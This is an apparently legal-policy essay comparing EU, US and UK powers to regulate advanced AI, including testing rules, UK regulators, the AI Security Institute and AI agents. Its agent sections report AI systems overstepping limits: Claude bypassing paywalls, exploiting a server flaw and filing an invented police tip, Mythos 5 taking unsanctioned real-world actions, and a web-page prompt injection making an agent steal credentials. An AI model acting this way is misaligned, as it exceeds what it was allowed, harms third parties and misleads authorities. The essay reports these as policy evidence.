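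A law that requires chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with children appears to regulate a product after release. It probably survives if a company can comply by adding a filter, but if the company has to retrain the model, a court might decide that the law really regulates development. The law's validity could then depend on engineering, and change as the engineering improves. Bullock also expects the draft to override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, but that is less certain because much of the law concerns how organisations use such tools and what they must tell the people affected.

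The test rule would probably be among the laws that states could not pass. The draft defines development as a developer's acts before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Unless internal use counted as deployment, a state law requiring a test before such use would directly regulate development. The federal audits would not fully replace the state test, since Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. For three years, a state might be unable to stop a company from using a model that the company's own auditor considered dangerous, and the federal regulator might have no clear power to stop it.

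### Matching pre-emption to federal rules

Bullock thinks the federal government should take the lead on advanced models because it can hire more experts and write detailed rules. Illinois, by contrast, has not given any agency explicit power to set standards for the auditors its law requires. But Bullock supports narrower pre-emption, and recommends in *AI Federalism* that Congress override only the kinds of state law that its own rules replace. A federal law on safety reports might displace state laws on safety reports, but not those on self-driving cars. If Congress wants no government to regulate something, it should decide that deliberately and for a subject it understands.

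The United States divided power over earlier technologies in roughly this way. The Airline Deregulation Act stopped states from regulating fares and routes but left them free to make rules about lost luggage and airport zoning. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI safety. The federal government controls radiation safety, so a state could not refuse a reactor on those grounds, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California suspend construction of new reactors because the state's reasons were economic.

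Bullock also prefers short periods of pre-emption and suggests that even three years may be too long for AI. If Congress had frozen state laws shortly before ChatGPT's release in 2022, it would have had little idea what people would soon want to regulate. An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider pre-emption, though companies that had grown used to having no state rules would lobby for an extension.

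Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. An official at AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the Act's "narrower preemption" of state law in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differing state laws to survive the change in control but think it could also produce a federal standard.

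## The UK: an unlimited Parliament and limited regulators

The UK Parliament could pass the test rule without showing that it would help trade or that running a model affects commerce. It could act out of fear of a catastrophe or for any other reason. A model that never leaves its developer's building is the hard case for both the EU and Congress, but not for Parliament, whose power to legislate does not depend on the model being sold or crossing a border.

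A developer could not get a court to annul an Act of Parliament. The Human Rights Act 1998 lets senior judges declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but that Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. Devolution does not legally limit Parliament either. Parliament normally asks the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland for consent before it legislates on matters they control, but in 2017 the Supreme Court held that courts cannot enforce this convention.

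Unlike Parliament, ministers and regulators have limited powers. In 2016 the Supreme Court stopped a minister from denying civil legal aid to most people who had never lived lawfully in the UK for a year, because the statute the minister relied on did not allow exclusion on that ground. A minister or regulator who tried to impose the test rule under a statute about something else would probably lose for the same reason.

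### Four regulators and their triggers

At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. This is deliberate. According to RPC's *UK AI regulation* (2026), the government rejected a new AI regulator in a 2023 white paper and asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), repeated that the UK should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This approach leaves no obvious regulator for a model that nobody outside the company that developed it has used yet.

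Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act applies mainly to services with links to the UK that offer search or let users share content with each other, so a chatbot that does neither can fall outside it. In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where the images spread, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. The Act also exempts tools that a business keeps for internal use, which is where the test rule would matter most.

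Lawful misinformation is also outside Ofcom's powers. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that lawmakers had deliberately left out harmful but legal content, except where it harms children. If a model wrote thousands of posts telling adults that a safe vaccine causes infertility, Ofcom would usually have no power to act.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had a clearer legal basis for acting on the Grok images. It enforces the UK's version of the GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, and its powers depend on somebody processing personal data, which includes pictures of identifiable people. It opened investigations into both X and xAI. But the limits of its remit can take years to settle. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal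 decided in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025. The ICO would also have little to investigate if an AI system caused harm without processing personal data, for example if an agent trained on engineering manuals shut down a town's water pumps.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against anti-competitive agreements, abuses of a dominant position and harmful mergers, mostly under the Competition Act 1998 and the Enterprise Act 2002. It spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become control.

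The CMA also protects consumers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can fine a trader up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for a first breach without going to court, which the FTC usually cannot do. However, the Act mostly judges a practice by whether it might change an average consumer's decision about a product. This makes it hard to argue, as in *Neovi*, that a company can treat people unfairly even if they never dealt with it. If a developer described its model honestly and criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the CMA would have no obvious case.

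The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which covers Great Britain, gets its powers from the Equality Act 2006. It can investigate an organisation that it suspects of breaking the Equality Act 2010, and it can support individual claims. It helped fund the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to the app after its facial-recognition checks failed and received a settlement in 2024. The 2010 Act protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability but not poverty. A hiring tool that rejected everyone from poor neighbourhoods would be lawful under the Act unless it also put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The EHRC can hold wider inquiries into human rights, but these lead only to recommendations. Its enforcement powers would therefore be poorly suited to dealing with a model that endangered everybody equally.

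None of these regulators could adopt the test rule. As Computer Weekly reports, Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC cannot approve or refuse new AI products in advance, and the CMA has no general power to do so either. The ICO comes closest. If an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people, and it cannot reduce that risk, it must consult the ICO first, and the ICO can forbid the processing. Developers train most large language models on text that includes personal data, so the ICO might be able to stop a training run, but only because of how the developer handled people's data, not because the finished model might copy itself to other computers.

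### Whether regulators need money or powers

The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the human rights committee that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. The regulators told the committee that the Equality Act already gave them most of the legal framework they needed to address discrimination and other rights harms. They also preferred better coordination to a single AI regulator, and some already coordinate, for instance on AI agents.

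In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, Smakman and Davies (2024) found that developers and users of AI in most sectors face few requirements to make sure their systems are safe or effective before putting them into use. By contrast, a drug company needs authorisation before it can sell a new drug. Smakman and Davies also point out that the white paper's approach gave regulators no new statutory powers. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute sees merits in using existing regulators but thinks many of them lack powers, money and expertise.

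These views conflict less than they seem to. The regulators were talking mostly about harm that occurs when an organisation uses a system, and a larger budget would clearly help with that. If a council's software wrongly refused housing to disabled people, the EHRC could investigate but might lack the staff. Smakman and Davies were also concerned with what happens before anyone uses a system, which more staff would not address. Ofcom could double in size and still have no right to examine an unreleased model. Existing regulators would also, unsurprisingly, prefer more money to a new rival.

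Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee found the existing framework inadequate and noted that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. The committee recommended an independent statutory oversight body that could set codes of practice and punish companies.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

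The UK already has an organisation that could carry out the tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). By April it had tested over 30 models. It examines what models can do, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and whether their safeguards work. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

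AISI can do this only if developers agree. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. According to a Computer Weekly article, MPs were concerned in 2024 by reports that AISI could not get some models before release, although companies had agreed to provide them.

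Access had improved by July 2026. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister told Parliament that month that AISI was receiving recent leading models before their release. But in October, by which time AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among other models, Narayan disclosed that ministers had been working with the labs and the US government "to retain access". Access that needs this much diplomacy is not very secure, and a foreign government could presumably end it by changing its position.

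If AISI and a developer disagreed about whether a model was safe, AISI could only warn the company and ministers, much like CAISI in the US. It could not delay the release, stop the company's own staff from using the model or make the company report what happened next.

Narayan's September statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), names AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic as organisations whose AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. AISI's incident happened during a test for which it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. A law that made tests compulsory would therefore need to cover how testers keep their own tests safe.

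The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Parliament could give these powers to AISI or to a separate body. A separate body might be better, since engineers may speak more freely to AISI's researchers if they cannot fine their employer. AISI would then still need a legal right of access to models, or the regulator would have to get them for it.

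### Promised and pending laws in December 2026

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year, which set out the new government's plans, made a similar commitment. The government had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Ministers had said the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. RPC notes that they were expected to publish it in late 2024 and apparently delayed it to stay in line with the US. A private member's bill to create an AI authority got no further than its first reading in the House of Lords.

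In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would instead create "sandbox" powers to relax existing rules temporarily so that companies could try new products under supervision. A hospital might use them to try a diagnostic tool that current rules would not allow. The bill would also reinforce regulators' focus on growth and innovation, which could make them more cautious about using their existing powers. Smakman and Davies found that similar secondary objectives in medicines and finance can compromise safety without much public benefit.

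The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but Rough reports that they had not used it by October. The power might help with a case like Grok's. Using it to make a developer test an unreleased model for signs that it could escape would be much riskier legally, for the same reason that the legal aid plan failed.

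The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced on 12 November 2025 (House of Commons, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025), is the most important measure now before Parliament. It would strengthen cybersecurity rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen these rules against loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses.

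The government then proposed a new clause that may go much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. If so, the clause would come closer to the test rule than any other UK measure has. But in Smith's example, the bill covers a developer because an energy company or data centre uses its model, which makes the developer a critical supplier. Smith's description of a power over AI companies in general therefore looks too broad, because a developer that used its model only internally and supplied no essential service would probably fall outside the bill.

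The bill was still not law on 30 November, when the government promised another amendment for a review of whether the rules should cover government services. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists tougher fines and faster reporting among the bill's effects but does not mention compulsory tests of AI models.

Some members of the House of Lords have asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers may already have a similar power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations, including bans on particular activities, when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law may not be enough. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers might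 be able to use this power against a model that was already attacking hospitals, but they could not use it for the test rule, because the emergency must have begun or be about to begin. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid pandemic, so courts would have little precedent to guide them.

### Why Parliament has not used its power

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. They include weak controls on training and internal deployment, no duty to produce safety evidence before release, no independent verification and no power to stop a deployment. A law that filled those four gaps would closely resemble the test rule. Regulators cannot fill them under their present statutes, but Parliament can pass a law to fill them all at any time.

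The government has so far chosen not to ask Parliament to do so. In a letter to the committee's chair in September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Less than three weeks later, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though for now this is only a request. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

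On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international principles for AI. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange, records the suggestion that these experts might work inside the labs. Burnham wants other countries to agree to the principles during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI the same day, but no bill on advanced models.

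Parliament can make laws about conduct abroad, and constitutional lawyers often say it could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris, but the UK can't easily enforce such laws. Firms based in the US and China develop most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Parliament could legally extend the test rule to a laboratory in California, but the UK would have trouble enforcing it, except by fining the company's British business or keeping its models out of the country.

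Either penalty could also hurt British users. Smith emphasises the UK's dependence on foreign models and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The figure for the EU was 11 per cent. A strict British test might cause more delays, and some companies might decide the UK market was not worth the effort.

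This is a good argument against expecting the UK to control AI development worldwide, but a much weaker one against passing any British law at all. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could apply the test rule to models that DeepMind or anyone else runs in the UK. Some of that work might move abroad, a risk that France and California also face. Parliament could also give AISI a legal right to examine models sold to British customers, which would add little burden for companies that already cooperate.

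## Whether these powers reach AI agents

The maker of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for and can test it for that job before selling it. An AI agent is harder to test, because its job may change from day to day. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for unusual drinks and adjusted its stock to suit the staff, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver orders in person. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

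The losses were trivial, but the two offices show that an agent's behaviour depends on its setting, including the tools it can use and the people it deals with, so a test before sale cannot cover every office. Responsibility is also divided. One company may make the model, a second may build an agent around it, and a third may decide which accounts the agent can use. If the agent pays a fraudster, any of the three may have caused the mistake, and perhaps none of them has the records to show which one did.

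Some harm comes from several systems acting together. Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. An inspector who examined one station's software might have found nothing wrong with it.

Agents still fall within Article 114, since companies sell them across borders like other software. It is less clear whether the AI Act, which the EU wrote before agents were common, contains suitable rules for them.

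### Agents under the high-risk rules

Most agents are AI systems under the act, whose definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy". But most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether software is high-risk usually depends on the provider's intended purpose. An agent sold for general office work might both rank job applicants and order stationery.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this problem. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible. This would close a loophole, but it could also make an office agent high-risk for a customer who uses it only to order stationery.

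Classification would still be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, in which nearly 40 per cent did not clearly belong in any risk category. They give the example of an agent that analyses leases. The agent is ordinary office software until somebody uses it in a lawsuit. Its work may then resemble a court's evaluation of evidence, which is on the high-risk list.

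The provider of a high-risk agent must make it appropriately accurate, but accuracy requires a right answer. An agent that divides a limited housing budget among families has to balance need, fairness and local policy, and there is no set of correct answers to check its decisions against. Gardhouse and colleagues think the act's requirement of robustness, meaning stable performance when conditions change, suits agents better. However, the act mostly links robustness to technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. The vending machine had no technical fault when Claude sold the cubes at a loss, and a backup copy of Claude would probably have done the same.

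The act also requires providers to review risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents whose problems emerge slowly. But this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does little about the risk created when a customer gives an agent the password to the company's bank account.

Human oversight is the other main safeguard. A person must be able to understand a high-risk system, override it and halt it, for example with a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues object that agents may act too fast for anyone to follow and that some actions are irreversible. For example, a stop button cannot recall an email that has already been sent. They also argue that the act makes providers design oversight measures without clearly making deployers use them. This criticism may be slightly too harsh, since deployers must follow the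 provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. Still, it is unclear whether a firm would break the law by switching off a recommended approval step for large payments.

### Agents under the rules for general-purpose models

The rules for the most advanced models suit agents better, largely because of the Code of Practice. Its signatories must test a model with the kind of software and tools that would turn it into an agent. They must also look for unexpected behaviour, consider whether the model might collude with other AI systems, and leave a safety margin for what the tests miss. For example, a developer could let a model handle simulated customer complaints for several weeks and check whether it starts inventing refunds to improve its ratings.

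Gardhouse and colleagues consider this framework comparatively comprehensive, but doubt that it can prevent harm that builds up over many steps. A filter that can block a request for somebody's password is much less likely to detect an agent that obtains it through twenty harmless-looking actions. Developers also cannot foresee everything an agent will read. In one attack, hidden instructions on a web page caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code.

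The computing threshold is another weakness. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that training compute would not meaningfully show whether an agent poses systemic risks. This seems right, because much of an agent's power comes from its permissions. A small model that can move a hospital's money or change its patient records may be more dangerous than a large one that can only answer questions.

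California and New York avoid part of this problem by basing their heavier duties on the size of the developer as well as the model. But as Gardhouse and colleagues note, that leaves out capable agents from small companies.

### Oversight after release

Meyers and colleagues argue that agents fit neither of the act's main categories. An agent is a complete system, not a model, but it may be as general as a model. The act has a category for general-purpose AI systems, but few rules apply to it. An agent might also move in and out of the high-risk category as its tasks change. A cautious provider might therefore apply the high-risk rules to everything, so an agent that mainly books holidays would need the same paperwork as a hiring tool.

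Meyers and colleagues also point out that the deployer often controls more of the risk than the provider does, because the deployer sets the agent's goals and permissions. Yet the act puts most of the burden on providers. They therefore want stronger oversight after release, including more monitoring and incident reporting, and a shared incident database like those in aviation. Everyone involved in supplying or using an agent would have to share the information that others needed. At present, the act does not require the provider of a model below the systemic-risk level to exchange information about serious incidents with businesses that build on the model.

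Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI agents, are among the CERRE members that supported the paper. Such companies might well prefer monitoring to checks that delay a sale, but Gardhouse and colleagues also want regulators to monitor agents continuously after release. The CERRE paper is less convincing when it suggests that regulators would have to stop assessing agents' risks in advance. Testing an agent before release can reveal that it ignores spending limits, which is better than finding out after it has emptied an account.

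Stronger oversight after release would not need a new legal base, because market surveillance is already part of EU product law and Article 114 supports it for products such as toasters and medical devices. The practical obstacles are greater. Providers have to report a serious incident only when they can establish a causal link to their system or model, which is difficult if an accident involved two agents, a payment tool and a weak password. The AI Office also has trouble competing for people who could investigate. Gardhouse and colleagues put its basic pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

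They conclude that agents pose more a problem of "regulatory fit" than of scope. That is mostly true, but their own evidence includes some gaps in scope. Makers of the tools that agents use, such as programs for sending payments, are neither model providers nor system providers under the act. For high-risk agents, the act relies mainly on a contract between the agent's provider and the toolmaker, and for other agents it does not require one.

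### Search engines and other old categories in the UK

The UK has no AI Act to adapt, so its regulators have asked how far their existing remits extend. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. In their joint paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), all four regulators agree that agents fall within existing UK law, and that an organisation remains responsible for legal compliance however autonomous its agent is.

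A single AI agent can fall within several regulators' remits. A shop's sales agent, for example, might recommend a sofa, arrange a loan and pass the customer's address to a delivery company. The Information Commissioner's Office could examine how the address was used, the Financial Conduct Authority could examine the loan, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could examine whether the recommendation was misleading. The CMA had already issued guidance on 9 March for businesses that use agents (Lewis Silkin, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI*, 2026). Agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously are a particular concern, because the customer may never see what they have agreed to.

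Ofcom's role is less obvious. The law firm Ashurst says in *DRCF*, its commentary on the joint paper, that an agent that gathers information from several websites and presents it to a user might be or contain a search engine under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, such as fraud, or content harmful to children. Ashurst presents this as a previously hidden risk for businesses, but Ofcom had already said in 2024 that AI tools that can search more than one website could be search services.

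It is reasonable to treat some AI agents as search engines. A person who asks an agent to find the cheapest car insurance is searching, whether the agent returns ten links or one recommendation. But Ofcom's search duties concern what the user encounters, while much of the danger from an agent lies in what it does. If the agent shows the user a fake insurer's website, the duties are clearly relevant. If it sends the fake insurer £600 without showing the user anything, the loss is worse but the connection with search is weaker. An agent that only uses one company's own database would probably not be a search engine.

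The DRCF paper, which is not a statement of policy, covers only risks that the forum's members are "mandated and best placed to address", and leaves out broader social risks from agents. Wiggin, another law firm, reports that the forum also suggested releasing new agent capabilities gradually so that they can be monitored in real time. The four regulators could encourage this, but they have no general power to order it.

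### An agent that files a false police report

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

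Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder in the city. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

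Responsibility was more divided in the AI Security Institute incident mentioned earlier. The institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic made the model, but the institute connected it to the internet, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off.

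Both incidents happened in tests. To see how the law treats ordinary customers, suppose an estate agency tells an AI agent to compile a report on crime near a block of flats and to finish without asking questions. A website charges for the data, so the AI agent bypasses the payment page. It then finds a police form and uses it to report an invented sighting of a burglar. An employee who did both things deliberately could face prosecution, but in this case the agency's manager knew about neither.

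If the agency is in Lyon, the AI Act applies but requires little. The high-risk list covers software that police use, which doesn't include software that only writes to them. The agency has no duty under the act to supervise the agent unless the agent counts as high-risk because its provider failed to exclude the listed uses. The provider of the underlying model may have to manage systemic risks, but one false tip is not a systemic risk. It probably isn't a serious incident either, unless it leads to something worse, such as the arrest of an innocent person.

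The payment page involves a different EU power. Article 83 TFEU lets the EU set minimum rules on certain serious cross-border crimes, including computer crime, and is the basis for a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. Member states must punish people who intentionally break through a security measure to enter a system without permission, though they need not punish minor cases. They must also be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision let "a person under its authority" commit the offence for the company's benefit. The agent acted for the agency's benefit but is not a person. The false tip is a matter for French criminal law.

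In Philadelphia, the payment page falls under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentional access without authorisation. The Act relies on the commerce power and protects computers that affect interstate commerce, including almost any web server. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to the relevant part of a computer are "up or down". A working payment barrier seems to be a closed gate, but a notice that bots should stay away may not be. Intent is harder to prove, because the manager did not choose to get past the barrier. A prosecutor would have a better case if the agent had done the same thing the week before and the manager had kept using it.

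The most relevant law on the tip is a state law. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence while knowing that one has none but, again, the manager knew nothing about the tip. The FTC could act against the company that sold the agent if the company's advertisements promised that the agent would respect websites' restrictions.

If the agency is in Leeds, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised access and the Criminal Law Act 1967 covers wasting police time with false reports. Both offences require knowledge, so prosecutors would meet the same obstacle. Data protection law is more promising. If the invented sighting named a real neighbour, the agency would probably be responsible for processing inaccurate personal data, whether or not anyone intended it. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate, as could its French counterpart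 in the Lyon case. But if the tip described only "a tall man in a grey coat", there might be no personal data for either regulator to investigate, even though the police would waste just as many hours.

### Which gaps an amendment could close

Most of these gaps come from how legislators drafted the laws. Under Article 114, the EU could require agents to stop at payment barriers, keep a record of their actions and identify themselves when they write to a public body. It could also impose duties on deployers and toolmakers. The Commission could not make all these changes itself. It can add uses to the high-risk list only within areas the list already covers, such as employment and policing, so a new category for general agents would need legislation.

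The computer-crime directive has a similar problem. Article 83 would probably allow the EU to extend it to companies that recklessly let an agent break into other people's systems. In the US, Congress could impose a duty to supervise agents that operate over the internet, and Pennsylvania could extend its law on false reports to people who carelessly let an agent make them. The UK Parliament could make both changes in one act, but the four UK regulators could not, since none of their remits includes protecting police from false reports.

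The EU lacks some powers here. Article 83's list of serious crimes does not include wasting police time, so the EU could not simply create a general offence of using an AI agent to send false tips to police. It could still regulate how companies design the agents they sell, and each member state can punish the false report. Agents that an intelligence service uses only for national security are a more serious gap, because no amendment to the AI Act could bring them fully under EU control.

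The test rule would also need careful drafting to work for agents, because a model may pass the test and then become dangerous when somebody connects it to a bank account or a water company's control system. The rule could require testers to try the model with realistic tools, as the Code of Practice does, and could require a new test when a developer adds a powerful tool. Extending that duty to customers would be much harder, because an office manager can connect an agent to a new account in minutes and may not think of this as developing a system.

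## Whether these powers reach catastrophic misuse

Someone who wants to build a weapon with AI usually has to subscribe to or download somebody else's model. The EU can use market law to place duties on the supplier before that person gets access, so market law suits misuse better than many other AI dangers. A thief or disloyal employee might obtain an unreleased model, but few people are in a position to do that.

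### What the Code of Practice requires

Weapons and cyberattacks are two of the four systemic risks in the Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must consider whether a model would let people carry out attacks they could not carry out before, and whether it would help capable attackers do more damage.

A signatory first has to work out how the harm could happen. It then tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. A developer might ask two groups of biology graduates to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, one with the model and one without. If the group with the model did much better, the developer would need stronger safeguards before going ahead. The Code's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, and giving access to vetted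 users first.

Signatories must also protect the model's weights from outsiders and their own staff, since a thief could strip out the safeguards. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, and two days to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

All this rests on Article 114, so a market law can deal with weapons. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet its duties under the act. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, also based on Article 114, protects the targets of cyberattacks by making hospitals, power companies and other essential services manage their cybersecurity risks.

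The Code's weaknesses have little to do with its legal base. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Some safeguards also stop working once a company publishes a model's weights, because a filter on the company's servers cannot block requests to a copy running on someone else's computer.

### A protein model outside the systemic-risk rules

ESM3, from the US company EvolutionaryScale, is a model for designing proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. A chemist might use it to find an enzyme that survives high temperatures, but the same ability could help someone design a harmful protein.

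In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier, including design and weaponisation. They admit these judgments are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to use it. The paper therefore doesn't establish that ESM3 is dangerous. Its more important finding is that the systemic-risk rules might not apply to a model like ESM3 even if it were dangerous.

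Those rules cover only general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The act does not say whether many tasks within one science are enough. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asked whether the definition covered even GPT-3, an early language model. The act's wording gives mixed evidence on ESM3. One recital treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on large amounts of data, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. The next recital's examples involve text, audio, images and video. But an annex on designating models with systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind.

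Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover biological models. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, which are not among these outputs. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples of what the rules exclude. However, the guidelines are not binding, they call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

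Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 meets the computing part of the test, at about 10²⁴ operations. This appears to be a mistake, because EvolutionaryScale reported that figure for its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, and training the smallest would have taken far less than 10²³. Only the smallest version is available for anyone to download, while people use the largest through the company's own filtered service. If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the rules might therefore cover the largest version but probably not the downloadable one.

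The gap therefore comes from the act's vague definition and the Commission's narrow reading of it, not from the legal base. Companies supply both biological models and chatbots across borders, and differing national safety rules would obstruct trade in both.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under the existing act, revise its guidelines, or ask lawmakers to amend the act so that a model could pose a systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls, though these would not stop misuse by someone already in the EU. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term option and would combine it with new guidelines.

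Designating ESM3 might be harder than has been suggested. The Commission would have to show that it is a general-purpose model and that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale could argue that ESM3 is not general-purpose because it cannot do tasks such as writing an email. Amending the act would take longer but would be much easier to defend in court.

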